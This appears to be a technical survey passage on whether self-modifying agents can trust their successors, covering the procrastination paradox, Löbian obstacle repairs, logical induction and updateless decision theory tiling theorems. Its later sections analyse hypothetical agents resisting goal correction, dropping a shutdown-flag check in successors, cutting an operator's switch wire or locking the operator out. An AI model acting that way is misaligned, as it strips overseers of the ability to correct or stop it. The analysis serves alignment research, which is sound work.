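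The method also suits some goals better than others. An agent that had to prove "the button gets pressed within κ steps" would apparently have to press it at once and reject a good plan to press it tomorrow, because κ might be 0 and any later press would be too late. The formal details also matter, since Fallenstein wrote a further note about one formalisation in which mathematical strength decreases, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

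### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky's original note on the procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong when an agent trusts its successors too readily. In a simple version from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants somebody to press a button at some time and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

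The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it waits forever, always convinced that the button will get pressed.

The informal argument needs only enough trust in the next agent's reasoning and uses no formal proofs. A commenter on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the mistake to a recursion without a base case. Each agent shows that the button gets pressed if the next agent is right, but no agent shows that any particular agent presses it.

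Herreshoff's agents can fall into this trap. Suppose the agent at step n reasons in Hn and presses by default. It has the full soundness schema for Hn+1, so it can turn the argument above into a proof that waiting leads to a press. Every agent in the chain can do the same, and if they all wait, each has proved something false, because the H-theories are consistent but can still prove false claims about what eventually happens. Agents in Fallenstein's sound chain trust their successors only on claims that something never happens, so this argument gives them no reason to wait.

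An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button by default, because it cannot prove that its successor's reasoning is sound and so can't justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. A repair has to remove enough of the obstacle to let an agent make safe changes to itself, without letting it put off a task forever. They add that a scheme based on probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same paradox.

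Readers of the same forum post questioned whether this is a real danger. The paradox needs an endless series of agents, they argued, and if the universe is finite or the first agent sets a deadline, the last agent cannot pass the job on. They added that other reasoning methods also fail on infinite problems, and that discounting may help, since a very late press would then be worth almost nothing. One reply was that a person sees at once, even in the infinite case, that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal model that misses this has failed to capture something about good reasoning. Another reply, on discounting, asked whether a civilisation that flourishes for a very long time and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends.

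The doubts about infinity seem right about the button, because a machine with a deadline won't wait forever. But the paradox is also a simple test for an underlying fault in the agent's theory, which proves false claims about what will eventually happen. The example of the program that searches ZF for a contradiction depends on the same fault, and giving the agents a deadline would not make their belief about ZF true.

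### Acting on what is "assertible"

All the repairs so far keep ordinary logic and change the axioms. Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changes what counts as permission to act. Weaver considers a machine that may perform an action once it has established a sentence A, and collects cases, mostly from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which the machine ought to be able to act but cannot. Three of them, together with an endless chain of successors, give four desiderata for a repair:

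- **Indefinite tiling.** An agent can start an endless chain of successors, each of which approves the next.
- **Naturalistic trust.** The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine should accept A without checking the proof line by line.
- **Reflective trust.** The machine shows that its own theory has a proof of A, but the proof is too long to write out. It should accept A anyway.
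- **Quantified belief.** The machine shows that for every number n it can prove A(n). It should accept "A(n) for all n".

The programmers can restore naturalistic and reflective trust simply by letting the machine treat "A is provable" as permission for whatever A permits. This doesn't give the machine quantified belief, and it doesn't help if the machine has proved only "A is true or A is provable", a case Weaver credits to Cameron Freer. The machine also can't just ignore the word "provable" wherever it occurs. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Without "PA proves that" in either half, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

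Taken strictly, quantified belief is impossible for any consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list. Let A(g) be "g does not code a proof in this theory that 0 = 1". If a number g codes no such proof, the theory can verify this by computation. If g does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). So the theory proves that, for every g, it can prove A(g). If it could then conclude that A(g) holds for every g, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

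Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. Under the capture rule, if A, then A is assertible. Weaver omits the converse, release (if A is assertible, then A), because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification at once, including those that rely on release itself. Weaver also omits the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for sentences that mention assertibility.

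A version of the liar paradox shows why both release and excluded middle have to be dropped. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. That is a contradiction, so L is false. Without release, the argument stops there. With release, if L were assertible, it would be true, which it isn't, so L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L is both true and false. Excluded middle is a separate problem because it lets one prove that a contradiction is assertible.

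The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It can do this because its axioms are assertible, its rules preserve assertibility, and it can verify both facts. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because without release the system cannot infer "the system is consistent" from "it is assertible that the system is consistent".

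A machine that may act on assertible sentences can trust its assistant's report and its own unwritten proofs. It also gets a modified form of quantified belief: if it proves that A(n) is provable for every n, it can conclude that "A(n) for all n" is assertible. Weaver proves that permission to act on assertible sentences is safe if the arithmetic the system starts from is sound. The system then never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. The weak point is successors that act for themselves, and Weaver suggests letting them think but not act.

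### Knowing without knowing that one knows

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead keeps the counterpart of release, the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. It drops positive introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Positive introspection corresponds to condition D3 in the proof of Löb's theorem, and the proof fails without it. The paper shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief all contain or imply positive introspection, and that they fail once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs. The paper replaces positive introspection with a weaker principle linking belief to knowledge, under which an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement.

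Blocking Löb's theorem is not enough, however, because the principles that the new logics keep seem to contradict each other by a shorter route, which the paper does not discuss. Let σ be the sentence "I do not know σ". If the agent knows σ, then σ is true, so the agent does not know it. Hence the agent does not know σ, which is just what σ states, so the logic has proved σ. But the logics keep the standard rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know σ. Philosophers call this the paradox of the knower. It does not directly affect the belief part of the logics, since beliefs may be false, but the logics cover both knowledge and belief, and a contradiction in one part makes the whole logic inconsistent. The paper can't avoid this by banning sentences like σ, because it argues that any realistic agent must be able to handle them.

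The table sets the repairs against the four desiderata. Some entries are inferences from the definitions rather than published theorems.

| Repair | Indefinite tiling | Quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's descending theories | Yes | For proofs in later theories only | No, the agent's own theory is excluded | For agents that use later theories | False belief that ZF is inconsistent; can defer a task for ever |
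| Fallenstein's sound descending theories | For "never" goals | For "never" claims proved in later theories | No, the agent's own theory is excluded | For "never" claims by agents that use later theories | No general trust about what eventually happens |
| Parametric polymorphism | For goals about the next κ steps | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 | The agent cannot prove that κ > 0 |
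| Assertibility | Not for successors that act for themselves | Yes, as "assertible" | Yes, as "assertible" | Yes, as "assertible" | No release, and no excluded middle for assertibility |
| Löb-safe logics | No theorem | The logics have no quantifiers | By axiom | By axiom | No positive introspection; apparently still inconsistent with self-reference |

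## Can an agent that maximises expected utility trust its later decisions?

Most decisions have uncertain outcomes, so an agent that waited for proof of success would seldom act. In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore also considered agents that act once they can prove that the *expected* payoff is high enough. They used an example with a coin, simplified below, to show that this creates a new problem.

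Suppose a ticket costs $20 and pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads or $10 if it has landed tails. A builder and its successor will each buy the ticket only after proving that its expected payoff is at least $20. At even odds the expected payoff is $30, so the ticket qualifies. But if the successor has looked at the coin and seen tails, it knows that the ticket will pay only $10. It can still prove that the ticket is worth $30 at even odds, and the rule as written lets it buy. A badly designed successor might even buy *only* after seeing tails. A builder that knew only about the proofs would then expect $30 per ticket but get $10.

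The successor knows more than its proof includes. The soundness schema doesn't solve this problem, because the proof contains no mistake. To trust the successor, the builder needs to know that the successor's estimate accounts for everything the successor knows.

If it does, the successor's extra knowledge is a reason for the builder to trust it. A buyer who hasn't seen the coin gets $30 on average. A successor that looks first will buy on heads and keep its $20 on tails, which averages $35. The builder can work this out without knowing how the coin landed or what the successor will do, so the argument is consistent with the Vingean principle. The argument assumes that the builder can rely on the successor's probabilities, which is easy enough for a coin but harder when the probabilities concern mathematics or the agents themselves.

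### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Arithmetic cannot define its own truth, as Tarski showed. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that an agent can nevertheless have almost perfect knowledge of its own *probabilities*. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to the sentence φ, where φ may itself mention P. Their reflection principle is that, for any fractions a and b,

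if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So an agent that assigns a sentence a probability of 0.5 is certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within any narrower range around 0.5.

The reflection principle avoids the liar paradox because it gives the agent certainty only that a probability lies between two bounds. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would make the agent certain of that. This is the sentence G, so P(G) would be 1. Hence P(G) is 1. An agent with exact knowledge of its probabilities would then be certain that P(G) equals 1, and so certain that G is false, which is a contradiction. Under the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P(G) is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but never that it is exactly 1. It therefore still believes G, wrongly, but its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive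 fraction.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledged this limitation at the time.

Stuart Armstrong then asked whether Löb's theorem still applies when high confidence replaces proof. *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, a post from the same spring, uses the fair coin to show that it doesn't. The agent gives heads a probability of 0.5, and by reflection it is certain that this is below 0.9. So it is also certain of the statement "if I give heads a probability of at least 0.9, then the coin landed heads", because the "if" part is false. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then require it to be confident that the coin landed heads, but it gives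 heads only 0.5. A proof-based agent can't reason this way, because it can't in general prove that it lacks a proof. The usual derivation of Löb's theorem also fails here, because the agent loses a little precision each time it reasons about its own confidence, so the argument never quite reaches the level of confidence that its starting assumption requires.

This removes an obstacle but does little to show that the agent can trust its later decisions. In the coin example, the agent trusts its own high confidence only because it knows that it has no such confidence, but a builder needs to trust confidence that it can't foresee. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that probabilistic agents escape the Löbian obstacle, and add that no positive tiling result came with this observation.

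### Trusting one's later beliefs

The standard theory of expected utility assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so such an agent can't be unsure of the 87,653rd digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove or refute them, and keeps revising those probabilities.

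Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ will be worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the algorithm's probability for φ on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of established statements. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit using a strategy that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation.

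Under this condition, if a quick procedure generates an endless list of theorems, the market must learn to price them near $1 as they appear, however long their proofs are. If it went on pricing them well below $1, a trader could buy each one, wait for the theorem prover to prove it and collect the difference, for ever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas without proofs. For similar reasons, a logical inductor comes to expect that its own axioms will not yield a contradiction within any length of time that a computer can specify, even though Gödel's theorem prevents it from *proving* that they never will.

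It also copes with self-referential sentences like the liar paradox. If each day has a sentence that means "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents", the prices of these sentences converge on 80 cents. They stay so close to 80 cents that the market can't predict whether the next one will be above or below it.

A logical inductor's beliefs about its later beliefs matter more for tiling. It doesn't expect its probability for a sentence to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it should change the probability now. This doesn't imply that it trusts its later beliefs. An agent might give φ a probability of 0.5 and expect its later self to work out whether φ is true and then become certain of the opposite. Its later probability would be 0.5 on average, as it should be, even though its later self would always be wrong.

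Garrabrant and colleagues prove something that rules this out. Roughly,

P<sub>now</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If the agent learns that it will later be more than 80 per cent confident that a bridge is safe, it becomes at least 80 per cent confident now. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the soundness schema. The builder in the ticket example lacked this property, since its successor's proof that a ticket was worth $30 gave it no information about what the ticket would pay.

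The word "roughly" is needed because of one exception. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below p". If the agent learns that its later probability for φ is above p, it can tell that φ is false, so its current probability for φ falls to nearly zero. It can correct its later self in this way because it learns exactly whether the later probability is above p. The theorem therefore replaces that yes-or-no answer with a value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over a short interval. With this change, the inequality holds in the limit of large n.

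That limit is a serious restriction, because the convergence bounds are poor and the theorem doesn't determine how much trust the agent has on any given day. The theorem also concerns one reasoner at two dates, so it doesn't seem to apply to a successor that runs a different algorithm. Finally, a logical inductor only forms beliefs and doesn't make decisions. Trust in a later self's beliefs is of little use to a builder if the later self might use them to pursue a different goal.

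### Why keep the same goal?

An agent that can edit its own goal could give itself one that is always met. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a general-purpose learning agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility function, which gives the value of each outcome, rewards wins. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces this function with one that returns the maximum value whatever happens. Should the agent type it?

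The answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future, and there are two things to specify. One is whether it judges later events by the utility function it has now or by the one it will have then. The other is whether it realises that, after a modification, a *different* policy will be choosing its actions. (A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any history.)

| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes its later actions will come from | What it does |
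|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Sets its utility to the maximum |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it switches to | Makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent types the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, which is a loss by its present standard.

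The proof for the realistic agent runs by induction. Suppose it is considering a new policy that would respond badly to something it might observe at the next step. By its current utility function, the switch would cost it something if that observation came and gain it nothing otherwise. The agent gives every observation some probability, so the switch lowers its expected utility and it will not make it. Its next policy is therefore also optimal by the original standard, and the same argument applies to the policy after that. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that *some* optimal policy leaves itself alone. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, and shows that designers needn't write a penalty for self-modification into the goal. (A policy may still contain bad responses to situations that the agent never reaches.)

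This theorem is the clearest support for the old idea that rational agents protect their goals, and it is almost true by definition. An agent that correctly predicts the effects of each change, and judges them by its present goal, will not make a change that is bad for that goal. The agent must be perfectly rational, and it must compare policies by evaluating how each would respond to every possible observation. According to the Vingean principle, a builder can't do this kind of checking. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

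Everitt and colleagues list three cases in which such an agent is not what its designers want. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, the agent will resist correction. If they intended the goal to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will prefer to stop learning. And if they made the agent explore by trying actions that look second-best, it may remove this behaviour as wasteful.

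### Decisions that depend on what one would have done

In the chess model, the environment responds only to what the agent does, not to what it would have done in other circumstances. If the environment also responds to what the agent would have done, the agent can keep its goal, have accurate beliefs and still not trust its later self.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that updates on what it sees will then refuse, so before the toss it would, given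 the chance, modify itself to pay.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in the same year, removes the conflict. An agent that follows UDT chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. It evaluates every option with its prior, the probabilities it started with, so it pays the $10. Such an agent should have no reason to bind itself in advance, which makes UDT a natural candidate for a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem of this kind and set out to prove one.

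A policy here is a table with one row for each possible observation, showing the action the agent will take. Memories count as part of the observation. Some actions, called self-modifying, overwrite other rows. Each of these has an ordinary twin that looks the same from outside. For example, if the self-modifying action is to rewire a circuit with a soldering iron, the twin is to pretend to rewire it.

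This lets one replace any self-modifying policy with a plain one that behaves identically. Suppose a robot's table reads "Monday: rewire myself to press green tomorrow" and "Tuesday: press red". An onlooker sees the robot use a soldering iron on Monday and press green on Tuesday, so the effective policy is "Monday: pretend to solder" and "Tuesday: press green". If there are several modifications, they can be removed one at a time. The method assumes that this process ends and that the order of removal makes no difference, which excludes loops of agents rewriting each other and modifications that might fail.

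The theorem also needs the fairness assumption that a policy's utility depends only on its effective policy. A problem may penalise an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this sort, because any design would fail in an environment that penalised agents simply for leaving themselves unmodified.

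The version called UDT 1.1 picks the whole table at once, choosing the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior. Its tiling theorem states that it never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. This is because any self-modifying policy has the same effective policy as its plain replacement, so by fairness the two have equal expected utility.

It is hard to see this as trust, because one calculation fixes every action the agent will take, and no part of the agent has to form a view about another part whose choices it can't predict. A real agent can't settle its response to every possible situation in advance, so it has to do new thinking as situations arise.

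### One decision at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, fills in the table row by row. When the agent observes o, it picks the action a with the highest value of

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is utility and the expectation again uses the prior. It may be uncertain about what it does in the other rows, which is just what the Vingean principle asks for, but this uncertainty can lead it astray.

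Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice. After the first press, the experimenter erases its memory of the choice and tells it that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing if the two differ. It should obviously press green. But suppose that it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, whatever it does now. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red looks better whenever q is above 2/3. If q is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2, so the agent presses red. If it reasons the same way both times, it ends up with $5. (If the two choices looked identical to the agent, a single row of the table would cover both, and it would press green.)

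If the agent can also choose, on the first press, to press green and rewire itself to press green again, it will take that option because it is worth the full $10. UDT 1.0 is right not to trust itself in this game.

Demski and colleagues first prove a theorem by assuming that such problems don't occur. They assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions, taken singly, to be at least as good as the one its own policy would take. By fairness, the effective policy is as good as the original, so whenever the original would self-modify, the agent must judge the effective policy's corresponding non-modifying action to be at least as good. They reject this as an explanation of trust because it amounts to a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's decisions are good.

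Their main theorem tries to get the same conclusion from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. The notation can be simplified. Let m be a self-modifying action now, m′ its ordinary twin, and f the action that m forces at some other decision. Let x range over ordinary actions now, and y over actions at the other decision. E[x, y] is the expected utility if the agent does both, and E[x] is the expected utility if it does x and leaves the other decision open. The theorem has five assumptions:

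- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes exactly one other decision, and the action it installs there does not modify anything further.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** E[m] = E[m′, f]. Forcing an action is worth the same as pretending to force it and then taking that action anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions, x and y together. The agent expects at least as much from "whichever y belongs to the best pair", under that description, as it expects from the best pair itself.
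- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the y that looks best when considered alone is also the y in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that at the other decision it will do whatever looks best when considered alone, because that is how UDT 1.0 works.

The proof is a chain that starts with the value of modifying and ends with the value of leaving the other decision open:

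1. E[m] = E[m′, f], by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the highest value of E[x, f] over all x, because m′ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. That is at most the value of the best pair, the highest E[x, y] over all x and y, because f is one of the possible actions y.
4. That is at most the highest value of E[x, "whichever y belongs to the best pair"], by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. That equals the highest value of E[x, "whichever y looks best alone"], by Action Coordination.
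6. That equals the highest value of E[x], by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent was already certain that it would do whatever looks best alone, so adding this as a condition makes no difference.

So E[m] is no higher than the value of the best ordinary action, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the button game with q at 0.8, step 5 of the chain fails. The best pair of presses is green and green, but red looks best when each press is considered alone, so Action Coordination correctly excludes the game.

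In this theorem, unlike the one for UDT 1.1, the agent reasons about a decision it hasn't made yet. It knows which rule will determine its action but not what the action will be, and it concludes from the rule alone that it doesn't need to interfere.

### Knowing the value of a move before choosing it

The paper that proves the theorem describes the limits on self-modification as obviously severe, but predicts that later work can relax them a good deal. It suggests that some limit will always remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea. It won't have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

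Another weakness is that the assumptions place one expectation inside another. The agent has to estimate the utility of an action that it will choose using its own later estimates. This requires probabilities that refer to themselves. The 2013 reflection principle could supply them without contradiction, but nobody can compute them.

Faith in Joint Argmax worries them most. The agent need not know which action it will choose, but it must know how good that action will be, or else overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

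The assumption can fail. Suppose a chess program estimates that the best reply open to it next turn wins 60 per cent of the time. Allowing for its own misjudgements, it estimates that "whatever reply I settle on" wins only 55 per cent of the time. Hard-wiring the reply that now looks best therefore seems five percentage points better than leaving the choice open. An agent that doubts its own judgement in this way has a rational reason to restrict its later choices.

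To deal with such doubts, an agent needs a good account of uncertainty about its own computations. Logical induction is the obvious candidate, but it fits badly with UDT. An updateless agent defers to its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated wherever that does no harm. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin, with every degree of bias equally likely at the start, and first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega's prediction concerns only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, a UDT 1.1 agent should use them to estimate the bias, and should pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent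 should ignore them and pay. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right without a special rule. Demski and colleagues hope that an agent could treat the results of further computation as it treats the practice tosses.

UDT also needs to average over observations that a logical inductor assigns no probabilities to, because the sentences describing them are too long. An agent that is still thinking "observes" its whole state of belief, since that is what changes as it thinks. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of those sentences. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that extends the inductor's beliefs to these long sentences. This modification and some further conditions may be enough for a tiling theorem, but that is a conjecture.

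### Errors that average out

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous 2026 text, bounds the harm done when Faith in Joint Argmax fails. If the agent undervalues its own future choice by at most ε, step 4 of the chain holds with ε added. Every later step is an equality, so the error does not grow, and the agent prefers a self-modification to its best ordinary action by at most ε. In the chess example, ε is five percentage points.

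This part is simple and seems clearly right. The next claim is that learning shrinks the error, based on a model of a learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. The agent faces the same pair of decisions every round, keeps estimates of what each pair of actions is worth, and tests rival strategies that each come with a stated payoff. If a strategy keeps delivering its stated payoff, the agent must eventually do as well. The agent's average shortfall from the best pair therefore goes to zero. The assumptions behind steps 1, 5 and 6 can also fail by small amounts, and under suitable conditions those errors average out too. The conclusion is that the agent's preference for modifying itself, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero.

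An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it keeps making large errors. An agent that is wrong by $10 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on has an average error of four cents after a thousand rounds, but it will be wrong by $10 infinitely often. If the agent could change itself irreversibly in any of those rounds, a single error could have permanent effects. The theorem seems to suit small, repeated decisions much better than the single large step that people usually worry about with self-modification.

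Learning can't supply everything that step 5 needs. The text's main theorem still requires two conditions on the structure of the problem. The first is that one action is best now whatever the agent does at the other decision. The second, which the text calls the independence of branch probabilities, is that the agent's choice now carries no information about the other choice. To see why the second is needed, suppose that action A is worth 0.9 if the other choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better either way. But if choosing A is a sign that the other choice will be bad, and choosing B a sign that it will be good, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8.

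An agent can do without independence in two ways. It can confine itself to situations in which the action it takes is the best response to every possible action at the other decision. It can check this using its own estimates, but it may miss the best overall outcome. Alternatively, it can commit to exploring, trying every pair of actions infinitely often but ever more rarely. It then learns the value of each pair directly, and the theorem needs no conditions on how those values are arranged, provided that they stay the same from round to round. In the button game, an exploring agent would learn that choosing green at both decisions pays $10. Fine-Grained Fairness also lets it learn the value of a self-modification without carrying it out, by trying the matching pair of ordinary actions.

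The agent's commitment to explore also has to last. Everitt and colleagues warned that an agent may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The new theorem assumes the commitment but doesn't show that the agent would keep it, which looks like a separate tiling problem.

Two further features bring the result closer to the older theorems than its title suggests. First, the agent in the learning model chooses the pair of actions it estimates to be best, then carries out both. This is much like UDT 1.1, which chooses everything together, whereas part of the appeal of UDT 1.0 was that it didn't. Second, the agent and its modified successor share one set of probabilities. The text presents this as an advantage, because an agent that values both "modify" and "leave alone" by its current estimates needs no separate assumption that its later estimates are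 trustworthy. But a successor with better methods of reasoning would have its own estimates, and the builder would have to decide how far to rely on them. The text lists that case among its open questions.

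## Does trust about goals carry over to rules about how the agent acts?

The proof-based agents of 2013 and the expected-utility agents of 2025 both judge a successor by what it will bring about. Many safeguards instead concern how an agent acts, so showing that they will carry over to successors takes a separate argument.

### What the 2013 criterion guarantees

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder, A1, approves a successor A0 once it has proved that building A0 leads to ∅ or G. In the register example, where A0 writes two numbers and only the right pair pays, this means A0 ends up with $20 or $0 and never loses $1000. G covers only the money, so A1 has proved nothing about whether A0 will find the numbers by algebra or by trying pairs in turn, or whether it will take over every other computer in the building to do the search.

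The criterion doesn't even guarantee that A0 will try to earn the $20. A brick never writes to a register, so building one always ends in ∅, and A1 can easily approve it.

A successor can also demand more than its builder does. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, one successor adds a "barnacle", an arbitrary requirement B, to the goal G. Suppose B is "the larger number goes in the first register". A0 now acts only if T proves that its action achieves both G and B, so it may write 6 and 2 but not 2 and 6. A1's goal doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, but any action that achieves both G and B achieves G. So if A1 has the soundness schema for A0's theory, it needs only one extra line of elementary logic to approve A0.

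An agent with a barnacle must prove both G and B for anything it builds, so later generations can add requirements but can't drop any. The criterion doesn't limit how many they add. If a later agent adds "the smaller number goes in the first register", no pair of numbers can meet every requirement, and that agent and all its descendants do nothing. The first builder's criterion still holds, because the result is ∅.

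### Losing what the criterion leaves out

If a builder can approve a successor with a property it never asked for, it can also approve one that lacks a property the builder has. Suppose the programmers add a flag to the machine, a single bit of memory that an operator can set. They give A1 a rule to check the flag before each action and do nothing if it is set. Now take two designs for A0 that differ only in whether they include this check, and suppose the operator sets the flag after A0 has solved the equations but before it writes the answer.

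A0 writes nothing if it has the check, which results in ∅, and writes 2 and 6 if it doesn't, which results in G. Both results satisfy A1's criterion, so A1 can prove what it needs to about either design. A1 doesn't break its own rule by building the design without the check, because the flag was not yet set when A1 acted.

The 2013 criterion only permits this loss, but an agent that maximises expected payoff would prefer the design without the check. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator sets the flag in time, that design earns $20 on average, while the design with the check earns $18.

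Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes approving a property from preserving it. An agent is reflectively consistent if it will approve successors that think as it does. It is reflectively stable in some regard if it will build *only* successors that think as it does in that regard. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected payoff of at least $15 is reflectively consistent, because it will approve another satisficer. But it is not reflectively stable, because it may also approve a maximiser, which should earn at least $15 too. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable in that respect, because it will try to build only agents that care about the same thing.

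As with the satisficer, A1 can approve a successor that has the flag rule, but it can equally approve one without it. Tiling in the 2013 sense concerns reflective consistency. Demski's 2024 definition requires that no self-modification will change the property, which is much closer to reflective stability. A theorem about consistency does not establish tiling in this sense.

### Putting the rule into the goal

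The most direct repair is to add the flag rule to the goal as a deliberate barnacle. Let H be the condition "nothing writes to the registers while the flag is set". The programmers replace G with "G and H", and every later agent inherits H for the same reason it would inherit any other barnacle.

H is a condition on the history of the world, so it applies no matter who does the writing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* makes a similar point about penalties for changing the world too much. If such a penalty compares the facts about the world with what they would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent can't avoid it by building an assistant to do the work, because the assistant's effects count too.

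The same Löbian obstacle arises, since A1 must infer "this action achieves G and H" from "T proves that this action achieves G and H". However, a rule like H may be easier to pass on than many goals are. Fallenstein's sound theories let a builder trust its successors on checkable claims that something never happens, and H is one. They should also cover "once the flag is set, the machine powers down within ten seconds", because that means the machine is never still running ten seconds later, but they would not cover "once the flag is set, the machine eventually powers down". Adding a deadline would therefore apparently help a shutdown rule last.

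An agent can satisfy H in ways nobody intended. A0 could cut the wire between the operator's switch and the flag. The flag would then never be set, so H would hold, and A0 could write 2 and 6 at any time. For an agent that needs a proof, cutting the wire may even be the simplest way to get one. The programmers could add the condition that the wire stays intact, but A0 might then lock the operator out of the room.

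Under H, the agent is also responsible for what others do. If an unrelated program uses the same registers, A0 can't prove that nothing will write to them while the flag is set, so it must either do nothing or disable the other program.

Rules about how an agent thinks are even harder to put into a goal. "Stop searching once you have an adequate plan" is a rule about a computation, and a naturalistic agent can treat computations as events in the world, so a goal can refer to them. But a condition on all computations would also cover unrelated programs, such as chess engines. A narrower condition would have to pick out the computations that belong to the agent and its successors, and no description of outcomes does that.

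### Imposing it on the agent's own acts

The programmers could instead leave the goal unchanged and require only that A1 itself do nothing while the flag is set. A simple circuit can enforce this without anyone having to prove anything about another reasoner, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The rule also doesn't make A1 responsible for other people's programs.

But the rule covers only A1. A1 can obey it perfectly and still build an A0 that ignores the flag and writes to the registers. If the agent edits itself, it isn't clear how long the rule applies. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, every action leaves a successor, so a rule about "this agent's own acts" would seem to cover only one action.

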